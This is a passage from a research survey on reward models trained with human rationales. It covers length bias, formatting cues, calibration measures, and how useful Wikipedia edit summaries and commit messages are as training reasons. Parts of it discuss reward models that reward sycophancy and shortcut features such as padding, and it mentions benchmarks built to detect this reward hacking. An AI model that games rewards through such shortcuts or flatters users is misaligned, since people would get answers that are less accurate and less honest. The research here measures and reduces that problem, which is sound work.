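| Writes reasons (Con-J) | 68.0% | 58.7% |
| Gives only a verdict | 83.0% | 47.1% |

The gap between the columns is 36 points for the verdict-only judge and 9 points for Con-J. Writing reasons made the judge much less dependent on length, but no more accurate overall. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the verdict-only judge would be slightly ahead, at 65.1% against 63.3%, so an ordinary accuracy score would not have shown the benefit.

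Con-J's rationales contain no information about what a person had in mind, so its resistance probably comes from what the language model had already learned. Ye and colleagues found that, after training with format bias, the untrained language model was right on 85.6% of the pairs where Con-J did better than the scalar model, and on 49.8% of those where the scalar model did better. A language model has already learned that a correct solution is better than an incorrect one, and it tends to mention correctness when it has to write a reason. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that relying on this prior learning could become a problem if people's values differ fundamentally from what the model learned in pretraining. Human reasons would add the most in such cases, for example where an encyclopedia's standards differ from those of ordinary good writing.

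The quality of the rationales also seems to matter. In a small follow-up, Con-J reached 67.6% accuracy when trained on 3,181 judgments that GPT-4o had rated highly, and 64.3% when trained on the same number of lower-rated ones. But good rationales may be more common for easy problems, so the two sets could have differed in other ways.

### Length, formatting and agreement with the user

It is hard to find published experiments that add human reasons to preference pairs and then vary only length, formatting or agreement with the user. Hwang and colleagues ran the closest experiment, using simulated robots. Reasons helped their reward model after they swapped the colours of the cubes. They also report up to twice the performance of other methods when the reward model guided robots on new tasks. However, their reasons were synthetic, and their model compared clips of behaviour rather than text.

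The materials for a test with text already exist. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) introduces PreferenceHack, a benchmark that covers length, formatting and positivity. In its length pairs, the better response is a person's short summary of a Reddit post, and the worse one is a verbose, repetitive version with no new facts. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives simple measures of several shortcuts, such as the number of characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. The judges from the previous section would suit these tests because they come in matched versions with and without a reward for human reasons.

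Agreement with the user is a harder case than a planted cue. In the planted experiments, the labels are right and the shortcut only happens to correlate with them. But people tend to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs, and *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work that found such agreement to be one of the most predictive features of their choices, so the labels themselves are biased. An annotator who liked a response for agreeing with them is unlikely to write that down, so the rationale would give some other reason and leave the bias in place.

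General rules may work better here than reasons for individual pairs. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that adds up scores on a list of named behaviours. The language model Gemma supplied the labels, following Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), yet the fitted reward model gave it a positive weight. The researchers then required weights of zero or more for desirable behaviours and zero or less for undesirable ones, which made the reward model less sensitive to users' stated opinions. Unlike an edit summary, which covers a single edit, such a rule covers the whole dataset, but somebody has to think of it first.

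### Testing whether a stated reason drives the score

A judge's reason may sound right even if it didn't affect the verdict. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with small edits. It starts with two responses that a scalar reward model scores differently, and a proposed explanation such as "the reward model favours a friendly tone". A language model makes the lower-scoring response friendlier, which should raise its score, and the higher-scoring response less friendly, which should lower it. Both edits change as little else as possible. An explanation passes only if both scores move as predicted.

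GPT-4o's explanations passed this test 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. He and colleagues then trained smaller language models to write explanations, using DPO with passing explanations as the preferred examples and failing ones as the rejected examples. The best model's explanations passed 41% to 48% of the time. Some failures may be due to the editing model, which can change too little or too much.

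For one reward model, the best explainer's statements were enough to predict which response had scored higher in 92% of cases, but only 48% of the statements passed the test. An explanation can describe a real difference between two texts, and even correctly predict which scored higher, without naming the feature that raised the score. This is the same weakness as spurious correctness, here in explanations of a reward model's scores. A developer could use the test on a reward model trained with edit summaries. If the model has learned the reason in "rm promo wording", adding "world-renowned" to the neutral museum sentence should lower its score, and removing the word from the promotional sentence should raise that sentence's score.

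He and colleagues also used the explanations to retrain the reward models. From 50 pairs they identified six features that seemed to raise scores without improving the response, such as padding, formal vocabulary and repetition of the user's own details. They then used GPT-4o to add one of these features to the rejected response in existing preference pairs. The chosen response stayed the same, so the reward model had to learn to prefer it despite the feature added to the other. For comparison, they trained each model on the same number of ordinary pairs. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks that test resistance to such shortcuts.

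| Reward model | RewardHackBench: before | Ordinary pairs | Edited pairs | JudgeBiasBench: before | Ordinary pairs | Edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs alone produced more than half of each gain. On JudgeBiasBench, most of the improvement in the first two models came from the edits. The third model, which was already the most resistant, hardly changed. Its accuracy on RewardHackBench's sycophancy pairs fell from 79.5% to 77.1%, while the other two models improved by 3.8 and 1.0 points.

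### Edits as an alternative to reasons

The edited pairs contain no rationale, so the reward model learns from what changes between the two texts and what stays the same. It might learn from Wikipedia's edit pairs in the same way. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton tested this idea with film reviews in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). They paid people 65 cents per review to make negative reviews positive and positive ones negative, without unnecessary changes. For example, an editor might change "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic" in a description of a film's lost city. The genre, the plot and most of the wording stay the same, so none of these can predict the new label.

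A small neural network trained on 1,707 original reviews was right on 79.3% of new original reviews but 55.7% of revised ones. When it was trained on both the originals and their revisions, its accuracy rose to 81.7% on original reviews and 92.0% on revised ones. The combined training set was twice as large, but size alone is unlikely to explain the 36-point gain on revised reviews. BERT, a larger pretrained model, lost less accuracy on the revised reviews, but it lost more than 30 points on revised examples of the sentence task that Ross and colleagues used.

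The Bradley-Terry formula shows why this can work for preferences. Suppose a text's score is a weighted sum of its features, r(y) = w₁f₁(y) + w₂f₂(y) + … The gap between two versions is then:

r(B) − r(A) = w₁[f₁(B) − f₁(A)] + w₂[f₂(B) − f₂(A)] + …

Any feature with the same value in both versions cancels out in the comparison, so training on the pair can't teach the model to reward it. If an edit changes only one feature, the label alone identifies what made the text better, and an edit summary would add nothing.

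Few edits change only one feature. The museum edit changed the tone, the length, a figure and a source, and all four remain in the formula. Deleting the single word "stunning" changes both tone and length. Replacing it with "upstairs" keeps the number of words the same but adds information. An edit narrows the possible reasons why the new version is better to the features that changed, and a summary can help choose among them.

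Unchanged text isn't necessarily irrelevant either. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two people and compared the places they changed. On average, both people changed only 25.5% of the places that either changed, and only 16.2% in the longest reviews. There were many ways to reverse a review's sentiment, and each person chose a few. Similarly, a Wikipedia editor who removes one promotional word may leave others for someone else to remove.

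Editors' habits are a more serious problem, because more data can't average them out. The revised reviews from Kaushik and colleagues showed such habits. A network trained only on revisions correctly classified 89.1% of other revisions but only 62.5% of originals. The combined training set solved this because it had positive and negative reviews of both kinds, so signs of editing didn't predict the label. In an edit history, the later version always counts as the better one, so anything editors do habitually predicts which version is preferred. If 80% of edits shorten the text, a reward model can be right 80% of the time by choosing the shorter version. Including edits that another editor soon reverted would help, since the earlier version is the better one in those pairs.

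A developer could also balance the data. If 800 of 1,000 edits shorten the text and 200 lengthen it, keeping only 200 of the shortening edits and all of the lengthening ones would make length useless as a predictor. This would discard 600 pairs, and possibly some true preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier work in which balancing by length lowered a reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people wanted the longer response. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also cautions that people often have good reasons to prefer more detail.

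Editors sometimes have good reasons to cut text, and a summary such as "trim" can show when a cut was deliberate. A developer could use such summaries to keep deliberate cuts in the training set and balance length only among edits made for other reasons.

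## Measurements of calibration

A judge that is right 65% of the time has the same accuracy whether it attaches 65% confidence to its verdicts or 99%. The usual measure of the difference is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its verdicts that were right:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

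Here n is the total number of verdicts and nₘ is the number in bin m. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, use bins 0.1 wide, which is common. Take ten invented verdicts:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 |
| 75% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.4 × 0 = 0 |
| 55% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 |

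The ECE is 0.09, so confidence and accuracy differ by 9 percentage points on average. Ten verdicts are far too few for a real test. If the judge had got the fourth verdict in the top row right, the ECE would have been 0.03. The result also depends on bin width, as Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge.

A second judge, also right on seven of ten verdicts, gives each one a confidence of 70%. Its ECE is 0, but its confidence does not help find the three mistakes. A third judge is right on nine of ten and gives each verdict a confidence of 100%. It is the most accurate of the three but has the highest ECE, 0.10. Researchers therefore often add the Brier score, which depends on accuracy as well as calibration. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. The second judge scores 0.21 and the third scores 0.10.

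The same thing can happen with a scalar reward model. In the museum example, a gap of 0.8 between the scores gave version B a probability of 0.69. Doubling every score raises that probability to 0.83 but changes no rankings, so accuracy stays the same. Developers can reduce general overconfidence without any rationales through temperature scaling, which divides all the gaps by a constant chosen on labelled pairs. A rationale might add information about which pairs deserve less confidence than others.

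A low overall ECE can hide a judge's reliance on a spurious feature. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts, each with 80% confidence. It is right on 35 of the 50 that favour the longer response and on 45 of the 50 that favour the shorter one. Its ECE is 0, yet it is overconfident by 10 points on the verdicts that favour the longer response. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats verbosity bias as miscalibration within a group of verdicts and corrects it across many such groups after training.

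### Close calls and disputed pairs

When people disagree about which of two versions is better, the probability a judge gives each version should match the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of readers prefer version B, a judge that gives B a probability of 100% is overconfident. But a test that keeps only the majority vote will score that judge as correct, and even its expected calibration error (ECE) on such pairs will be lower than that of a judge that gives B 60%. A fair test therefore needs votes from several people on each pair.

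Annotators' preferences between two responses are often weak or divided. In HelpSteer2-Preference, their combined preference was only "slightly better" for a third of the tasks and rounded to zero for another 22%. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues left the 22% out of training. These included pairs where two annotators slightly preferred one response and a third slightly preferred the other, for which a sensible probability would be about two-thirds. Excluding them probably made the labels cleaner, but it also removed many of the examples from which a reward model could learn to assign intermediate probabilities.

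Overconfidence on these pairs matters in RLHF because the language model learns from the size of the reward. If a trivial rewording raises the score as much as correcting a factual error, training encourages both equally. Radharapu and colleagues point out that developers could give uncertain judgments less weight in training or send them to human reviewers, which only works if confidence reflects how likely a judgment is to be correct.

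Reward models also seem to do worse where people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), one 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.25 across 500 comparisons, but at only 0.11 on the 65% with the most disagreement. Part of this drop may be unavoidable, because human scores probably vary less from pair to pair when most pairs are close.

### What a reward score means

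HelpSteer2-Preference compares Bradley-Terry models with regression models, which learn to predict an annotator's helpfulness rating from 0 to 4. Regression scores have a fixed meaning, with 4 for perfectly helpful, 3 for mostly helpful and 0 for not helpful. Bradley-Terry scores have no such scale, because the loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. The best model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and we can interpret a score of −5 only by comparing it with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

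Wang, Bukharin and colleagues call the regression scores well calibrated for this reason. Calibration in this sense differs from a low ECE, because a rating of 3 is not a probability that people will prefer the response. Even accurate helpfulness ratings can't predict every preference, since annotators still preferred one response overall in 45.5% of cases where two responses had the same rating.

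The annotators' ratings of preference strength could help with calibration, but the best-performing loss in the paper does not use them that way. It multiplies the loss on a pair by 1, 2 or 3. Suppose that concise answers beat detailed ones in 60% of pairs, always slightly, and lose in the other 40%, always by a lot. A model that cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart minimizes this loss by giving the concise answer a probability of

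(0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3) = 0.33

although people prefer it 60% of the time. The weighting may be useful for training a language model, since it avoids the more serious losses, but the output is no longer an estimate of how often people prefer something.

To improve calibration, a developer could convert the strength into a target probability q and use this loss:

loss = −q · log σ(gap) − (1 − q) · log σ(−gap)

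The ordinary loss sets q to 1, so it keeps falling as the gap widens. With q at 0.6 for "slightly better", the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.41, and with q at 0.95 for "much better", it is lowest at 2.94. These values of q are invented. Real ones could come from checking how often a second annotator agrees when the first chose "slightly better".

### Reasons that a judge writes before its verdict

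HelpSteer2-Preference reports no ECE or Brier score in its main results. The main results of the other experiments on training with rationales are accuracies, win rates and rates of matching reasons, which don't measure calibration. It is therefore an open question whether training on human reasons improves a reward model's calibration. Most of the recent evidence on calibration is about judges that write their own reasons, usually without training on human ones.

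Measured calibration also depends on how researchers obtain the model's confidence. One way is to read the judgment distribution, which is the set of probabilities the model assigns to the possible verdicts at the point where it names one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) did this in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, using GPT-4o on MT-Bench, a set of conversations in which many pairs of answers have several human votes. When the judge wrote a short explanation first, its accuracy on pairs with unanimous votes rose from 85.9% to 87.3%. But the mean squared error between its probabilities and the average human vote, measured on all pairs, rose from 0.101 to 0.136.

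The explanation removed most of the judge's uncertainty, reducing the average standard deviation of its judgments from 0.114 to 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang, Zhang and Choi explain that the model commits to one line of reasoning. After writing a sentence about promotional wording in version A, it will almost certainly choose B, even if another opening sentence would have led it to choose A. They did not test whether averaging over many explanations would restore the uncertainty. With the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, explanations raised accuracy from 76.5% to 80.0% and lowered squared error from 0.135 to 0.126, so they do not always worsen calibration.

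Judges can also state their confidence as a number, called verbalized confidence. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning first lowered the ECE of these numbers in two untrained judges, from 0.118 to 0.087 for Gemma-2-9B and from 0.185 to 0.169 for Qwen-2.5-7B. After the researchers trained the judges to predict how votes would split, the version that reasoned first had a higher ECE with Gemma (0.111 against 0.097) but a lower one with Qwen (0.110 against 0.134). The votes came from a language model playing different personas, so these results show how well the judges predicted simulated disagreement.

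The two methods may disagree because a stated number is part of the judge's argument. A judge can list points on both sides and then write "60%", whereas the judgment distribution after an explanation mostly shows whether the verdict follows from that explanation.

Training a model to reason seems to carry more risk than asking it for an explanation. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary chat models with models trained by reinforcement learning on problems that have one right answer. The tasks included hate speech, emotions and HelpSteer2 preferences. On items with strong disagreement, the reasoning-trained models predicted the split of human votes better than the chat models in only 18% of matched comparisons, compared with 62% on randomly chosen items. Asking ordinary chat models to reason before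 answering improved their predictions in about 70% of comparisons on both kinds of item.

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) contains an apparent counterexample. It measured the stated confidence of 14 judges on JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is objectively correct. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had an ECE of 0.12, against 0.36 for DeepSeek-V3. But R1 was also right 77% of the time, and V3 only 50%. If both were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence was about 89% and 86%. R1 would then have been no more cautious than V3, and its ECE would have been lower because it was right more often.

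An easy benchmark can hide overconfidence for the same reason. In Radharapu and colleagues' study, one judge, J1-Llama-8B, had an ECE of 0.007 on RewardBench and 0.263 on the harder JudgeBench. A low ECE on RewardBench would therefore be weak evidence that a judge is well calibrated on close calls.

### Training for confidence

The reward used in training helps to explain why reasoning models become overconfident. Under outcome-only training, a judge that is right 70% of the time earns 0.70 on average, whatever confidence it states. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that right-or-wrong rewards often harm calibration in question answering, and that adding a suitable penalty repairs it. Li, Li and colleagues trained their judges with a reward of this type, based on the Brier score:

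reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability that the second response is better, and y is 1 if the label favours that response and 0 otherwise. If people prefer the second response 70% of the time, stating 0.7 scores 0.79 on average, while stating 1 scores 0.70 and stating 0.5 scores 0.75. The average score is highest when the stated probability matches the rate at which people prefer the response, even though each pair has only one label.

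In one experiment, 50,000 pairs with one label each gave better results than 5,000 pairs with ten labels each, though the two groups also used different training methods. For Qwen, the Brier reward reduced expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.102, the lowest of any method. For Gemma, it reached 0.088, no better than the untrained judge that reasoned first (0.087) and slightly worse than temperature scaling (0.083). However, the trained Gemma judge agreed with the majority more often and had a lower Brier score.

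The rewards for matching human reasons in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* and similar work do not penalize overconfidence, so they might improve a judge's arguments without making it less overconfident. Researchers could easily check this with the matched judges from those experiments. They could run each judge many times on pairs with several human votes and compare the split in its verdicts with the split among people.

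### Human reasons as a sign of doubt

A human rationale could show that a preference was slight. "Both are fine, but B is a little clearer" justifies less confidence than "A invents a source", although both favor B. Reasons from several annotators could also explain a split vote. If one prefers A because it is thorough and another prefers B because it is short, the model can learn that people weigh these qualities differently and expect similar splits elsewhere. Without the reasons, the split could be due to carelessness.

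The closest evidence comes from a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *Seeing the Big through the Small*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave language models explanations from four annotators and compared the models' probabilities with the votes of 100 other people on 341 items. They measured the share of probability that would have to move for the two distributions to match. For Mixtral, explanations without the annotators' labels reduced this share from 0.34 to 0.29, and adding the labels reduced it to 0.23. For Llama 3, the explanations alone left it at about 0.26, and adding the labels brought it to 0.25.

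The models read these explanations at test time, which a reward model scoring new drafts could not do. The explanations may not need to come from humans. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) found that explanations a language model wrote for each possible label worked about as well as human ones.

Giving a judge reasons to read can also lead it to accept more wrong answers. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) showed judges the reasoning behind another model's answers. In one test, the share of answers that Qwen3-8B accepted rose from 64% to 94%, and the share it wrongly accepted rose from 37% to 58%.

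A proper experiment on training would need several votes per pair, with a reason and a strength rating from each annotator. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected votes and written reasons for 1,350 pairs of responses by AI agents, but with about 2.5 annotators per training pair. Two votes can only show a split of 100%, 50% or 0%, so the test pairs in particular would need many more votes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains reward models on vote shares from four datasets, including HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which also have written reasons. Researchers could therefore train one model on the vote shares alone and another on both the shares and the reasons. The model trained on shares alone is a serious baseline, because *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a model whose predicted range of scores reflects human disagreement without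 using written reasons.

### One editor's vote

Edit summaries seldom indicate how much an edit improved the text. "Rm promo wording" could describe the removal of one adjective or of a whole page of advertising, and a reader can't tell from it whether the editor found the old version unacceptable or slightly worse. An edit pair also records one person's choice. Li, Li and colleagues' results suggest that single votes can be enough for calibration, but only if there are many of them and the voters are typical of the people whose preferences the model should predict.

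Editors are not a random sample of readers. Suppose 100 people read version A of the museum sentence, and 99 leave it alone while one rewrites it as version B. The edit history then records one preference for B and none for A, even if only 55 of the 100 would have preferred B in a direct comparison. A reward model trained on such pairs could be perfectly calibrated about which version came later and still be badly overconfident about which one people prefer.

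Summaries might help to correct this if a developer combined them with data on whether each edit survived. In an invented example, if 98% of edits labelled "typo" survived and 75% of those labelled "rm promo wording" did, the developer could use these rates as the target probability q instead of a constant 1. Survival tends to overstate how often edits are improvements, because an edit can also survive when nobody looks at it.

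## Content studies of Wikipedia edit summaries and commit messages

How useful edit summaries are to a reward model depends on what editors write in them, which few studies have measured. Šakota and colleagues found so little data on the quality of edit summaries that they coded a sample by hand before training Edisum, a model that suggests summaries to editors.

### A hand-coded sample of 100 summaries

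Šakota and colleagues sampled edits from English Wikipedia in August 2023, taking 25 from each of four groups: unregistered editors, newcomers with fewer than 10 edits, editors with 10 to 1,000 edits, and editors with more than 1,000. They left out bots, edits without a summary, and edits related to reverts. Two of the researchers discussed the first ten summaries to agree on the categories, then each coded all 100.

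The low end of each range in the table is the share of summaries that both coders put in the category, and the high end is the share that at least one coder put there.

| | All | Unregistered | Newcomers | 10–1,000 edits | Over 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says what changed | 75–86% | 76–88% | 76–84% | 76–88% | 72–84% |
| Says why | 26–46% | 20–44% | 36–48% | 28–52% | 20–40% |
| Vague or misleading | 23–46% | 40–64% | 24–52% | 16–36% | 12–32% |
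| A language model could infer the reason from the change | 8–28% | 4–16% | 12–20% | 8–28% | 8–48% |

Both coders found a reason in 26 summaries, and only one of them found a reason in another 20. They therefore agreed on 80 of the 100, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. If each coder found a reason in 36 summaries, the middle of the range, two people guessing at that rate would agree 54% of the time (0.36² + 0.64²). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the coders covered:

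kappa = (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.57

Kappa was 0.50 for "vague or misleading". Both values are moderate. Coders could disagree about a summary like "fixed typo", because "typo" both describes the change and names the fault.

The sample is small too. For the share of summaries that give a reason, sampling error alone is about 9 percentage points either way with all 100 edits, and can be almost 20 points with the 25 edits in each group. The coders marked 10 to 16 of the 25 summaries by unregistered editors as vague or misleading, but only 3 to 8 of the 25 by the most experienced editors, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The most experienced editors were no more likely than the others to give a reason. If that holds in a larger sample, a developer who kept only their edits would get fewer vague or misleading summaries, but not a higher share that give a reason.

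The "misleading" category covers summaries that are too vague, such as "updated" without saying what, and summaries that mention only part of an edit, so the label mostly doesn't imply dishonesty. Wikipedia's page on edit summaries explains that a partial summary can mislead a reader who considers the unmentioned change more important, and recommends adding "and misc." to cover the rest. By that standard, "rm promo wording" would be misleading for the museum edit, because it leaves out the new figure and its source. This study can't measure deliberate misstatement, which is a separate problem.

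### Reasons that the change does not reveal

The coders thought that a language model given only the edit could describe what changed in 96–99% of cases, but could work out why in only 8–28%. A description of the change therefore gives a reward model almost no new information, while a reason often adds some. Šakota and colleagues point out that the reason usually depends on outside information, such as the content of a source or a news event.

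The study doesn't report how many of the stated reasons a model could also have inferred. At the middle of each range, 36 summaries gave a reason, and a model could infer the reason for 18 edits. Even if all 18 were among the 36, half of the stated reasons would contain information a model couldn't infer. At the least favourable ends of the ranges (26 stated and 28 inferable), there might be none. The coders also had low agreement on whether a model could infer the reason (kappa 0.32), and they were guessing at the abilities of language models that are now several years old.

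Šakota and colleagues print example summaries that show the kinds of reasons editors give. One editor wrote "fixed link to aias awards, it was at 5th, not 7th". A reader can see from the two versions that the number changed, but would have to check the awards record to know that the new number is right. Another editor removed the word "however" because it "doesn't make sense here". A third expanded the description of two people in response to a review of the article.

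A reward model could not infer the correction about the awards from the text, but the correction teaches it little about other sentences. The complaint about "however" applies to many sentences, but a good language model might have guessed it. The most useful summaries, such as "rm promo wording", probably fall between these two.

Reasons that depend on outside information are also hard to verify. A program can easily check that an edit summarized as "added artist" adds a name to a list. It would need the awards' records to check the award correction, and would have to find the review to check the third summary. Even after showing that a reason was good, the program would not have shown that it was the editor's real reason.

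### Summaries written by language models

Šakota and colleagues also had three master's students pick the best and worst of four summaries for each of 99 edits. The editor wrote one summary and GPT-4 wrote another. The other two came from versions of Edisum, which has only about 220 million parameters. One version was trained on editors' summaries, and the other on summaries written by GPT-3.5.

GPT-4's summaries were most often ranked best and least often ranked worst. The version of Edisum trained on GPT-3.5's summaries did about as well as the editors, with its summaries ranking above theirs on 22 edits and below on 24. The version trained on editors' summaries came last. Its summary of the "however" edit cited a section of Wikipedia's style guide on relative expressions of time, such as "recently". The model had apparently learned to cite guidelines but not to choose the relevant one.

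The students' guidelines asked for a reason only where the change didn't make it clear, so a good description could win without one. To examine reasons separately, one of the researchers coded 50 summaries from each of three sources. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Source | Change described correctly | Correct reason | Incorrect reason | No reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | 25 | 26 | 1 | 23 |
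| GPT-4 | 33 | 21 | 3 | 26 |
| Edisum, trained on GPT-3.5's summaries | 18 | 15 | 5 | 30 |

Editors gave correct reasons more often than GPT-4, which gave better descriptions. The researchers chose a mix of winning, losing and middling summaries, so the counts don't show how common correct reasons are. GPT-4 gave a correct reason for 21 edits even though the researchers had told it to explain only what changed, so the counts also understate what a language model can do. A current model asked directly for reasons would probably do better, so machine-written rationales are a strong alternative to human summaries when the edit itself reveals the reason.

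Editors still have the advantage of knowing why they made the change. In *GPT-4 writes better edit summaries than human Wikipedians*, a review of the Edisum study, Bayer notes that often only the editor has the necessary context. One reader commented that editors should write only the "why" and leave the "what" to a language model. That division of labour would also suit a reward model. Bayer cautions that the study covers only English Wikipedia, and that other language editions may have different guidelines and problems.

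### Short, abbreviated and preset summaries

The Edisum paper includes nine edit summaries written by editors, with a median length of three words. Among them are "in 1982", "added artist" and "lede; infobox" (the lede is an article's introduction). The longest, at 29 words, is the one that mentions the review. These are selected examples, but they show how little text a reward model might have to learn from.

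A short summary can still contain a precise reason if it links to a policy. Wikipedia's page on edit summaries encourages such links where a policy justifies the change, although it warns that abbreviations can confuse new contributors. A link to the neutrality policy is only a few characters long, and a developer could add the policy's detailed standard to the training text. Šakota and colleagues cite earlier research that found editors refer to policies more often as they gain experience.

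Wikipedia gives editors reasons to leave a summary, but not necessarily to make it informative. According to its page on edit summaries, other editors are more likely to revert an unexplained edit by mistake. An editor's application to become an administrator also shows how often they have provided summaries, but "Tweaks" counts as much towards that figure as a full explanation.

Editors can't correct a summary after publishing it. The page suggests making a dummy edit, which changes nothing visible, and putting the correction in its summary. A program that paired each summary with its own edit would keep the original error and attach the correction to two identical texts.

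Preset summaries are a more serious source of errors. Wikipedia's information page on canned edit summaries describes buttons in the mobile app that insert phrases like "Fixed typo" or "Added links". Some people tap one because it is there or because they think they must, so a substantial edit can be labeled "Fixed typo". In a 2014 report on Wikimedia Phabricator, the bug tracker for Wikipedia's software, an editor who checks new edits complained that this preset was very popular but "almost never accurate", and preferred no summary to a false one. This is one person's impression of an early version of the app, but a later Phabricator report describes other editors mistaking these summaries for attempts to hide vandalism.

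For a reward model, a wrong canned summary is worse than a vague one like "tweaks", because it links the improvement to the wrong feature. English Wikipedia automatically tags edits with canned summaries, so a developer can easily exclude those edits.

### How many useful summaries a month of edits contains

Šakota and colleagues report that more than 500,000 Wikipedia edits in August 2023 had no summary. They put the share of edits without one at 46%, ranging from 38% for the most experienced editors to 74% for unregistered ones. They then removed bot edits, edits with automatic summaries, edits that didn't change any sentences, and edits that reverted others or were reverted. This left about 600,000 edits with summaries.

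The researchers applied stricter rules, which left about 127,000 edits. They dropped edits with summaries shorter than 5 or longer than 200 characters, and edits by people who had made fewer than 30. They also kept at most three edits with the same summary.

Some of these rules would be wrong for a reward model, which needs many examples of the same reason to learn a general standard. The limit of three copies gives a summary-writing model more variety, but it would discard nearly every edit labelled "rm promo wording". The researchers also excluded reverts because their summaries often give outside reasons that a model can't infer. Reverts might be among the best sources of reasons, but the hand-coded sample leaves them out too.

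The coding study allows a rough estimate of how many of the 127,000 summaries would be useful:

| Requirement | Share that meets it | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a reason | 26–46% | 33,000 | 58,000 |
| Is also not vague or misleading | 54–77% | 18,000 | 45,000 |
| A model also could not infer the reason from the change | 72–92% | 13,000 | 41,000 |

The estimate assumes that the shares in the hand-coded sample also apply to the filtered edits, and that the three properties are independent. Both assumptions are doubtful. Summaries that give a reason are probably vague less often than others, so the second row may be too low. In the error analysis, which used filtered edits, 27 of the 50 editors' summaries gave a reason, which suggests that filtering raises that share. The same calculation for the 600,000 edits gives 61,000 to 196,000 useful summaries.

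Wang, Wang and colleagues trained their judge with 36,255 human-critiqued pairs from HelpSteer3. A few months of Wikipedia edits could match that number even at the low estimate, although each summary would usually contain only one reason. Finding the useful summaries is harder. Two trained coders reached a kappa of only 0.57 on whether a summary gives a reason at all, so an automatic filter will also make many debatable choices.

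### Reasons in commit messages

Software researchers have studied the same question with larger samples. In *What Makes a Good Commit Message?*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022) labelled 1,597 commit messages from five popular Java projects. On average, 56% of the messages described the change and gave the reason for it, 28% only described the change, 12% only gave the reason, and 4% did neither. The share that did both ranged from 42% to 82% across the projects. The two labellers had a kappa of 0.91, and outside developers agreed with 102 of 120 labels.

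About 68% of these messages therefore gave a reason, far more than in the Wikipedia sample. However, Tian and colleagues also counted messages whose reason was obvious, as in "fix typo a->an", or that linked to a bug report or discussion. They later examined 271 messages labelled as having both elements. In 19 of these, the only reason was a link, and about 49 left the reason out because it was obvious or easy to infer. If the same proportion of all the messages counted as giving a reason lacked a written one, only about 51% of messages had a written reason, slightly above the Wikipedia range.

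Commit messages in other projects are probably worse. Tian and colleagues cite an earlier study of more than 23,000 open-source projects in which about 14% of commit messages were empty and 66% contained only a few words. The links also show that the reason for a change may be recorded outside the message. *Automated Commit Message Generation with Large Language Models* (2024) describes how researchers also read the linked discussions when cleaning Tian and colleagues' dataset. A developer could follow similar references on Wikipedia, where editors sometimes write "see talk" and explain the edit on the article's discussion page.

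The reasons in commit messages may be easier to check than those in Wikipedia edit summaries. The most common type describes where and how an error occurs, and it appears in about 20% of the 252 messages that Tian and colleagues analysed in detail. A programmer can often reproduce an error and confirm that the change removes it, but there is no similar test for whether a sentence sounds promotional.

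When a project expects explanations, nearly all of its commit messages can contain them. In *Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel*, Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2024) studied 366 commit messages for the Linux component that stops a program when the computer runs out of memory. They found that 98.9% of the messages contained a reason, and that on average about 61% of a message's sentences did. In one message, a developer explains that this component needs its own limit on log messages because other parts of the system may flood the shared log.

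Dhaouadi and colleagues chose this component because they expected its messages to be well justified, so the result is close to a best case. They counted words such as "fix" and "cleanup" as reasons, and where three annotators disagreed, they kept every label that any of them had chosen. Under rules like these, "ce" might count as a reason on Wikipedia. Only 49 of 2,234 sentences contained a reason and nothing else, and most reasons shared a sentence with a description of the change or of the existing code. *CoMRAT* (2025) turns the analysis into a tool for other parts of Linux, which could show how far the result depends on this component.

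### Messages that do not match the change

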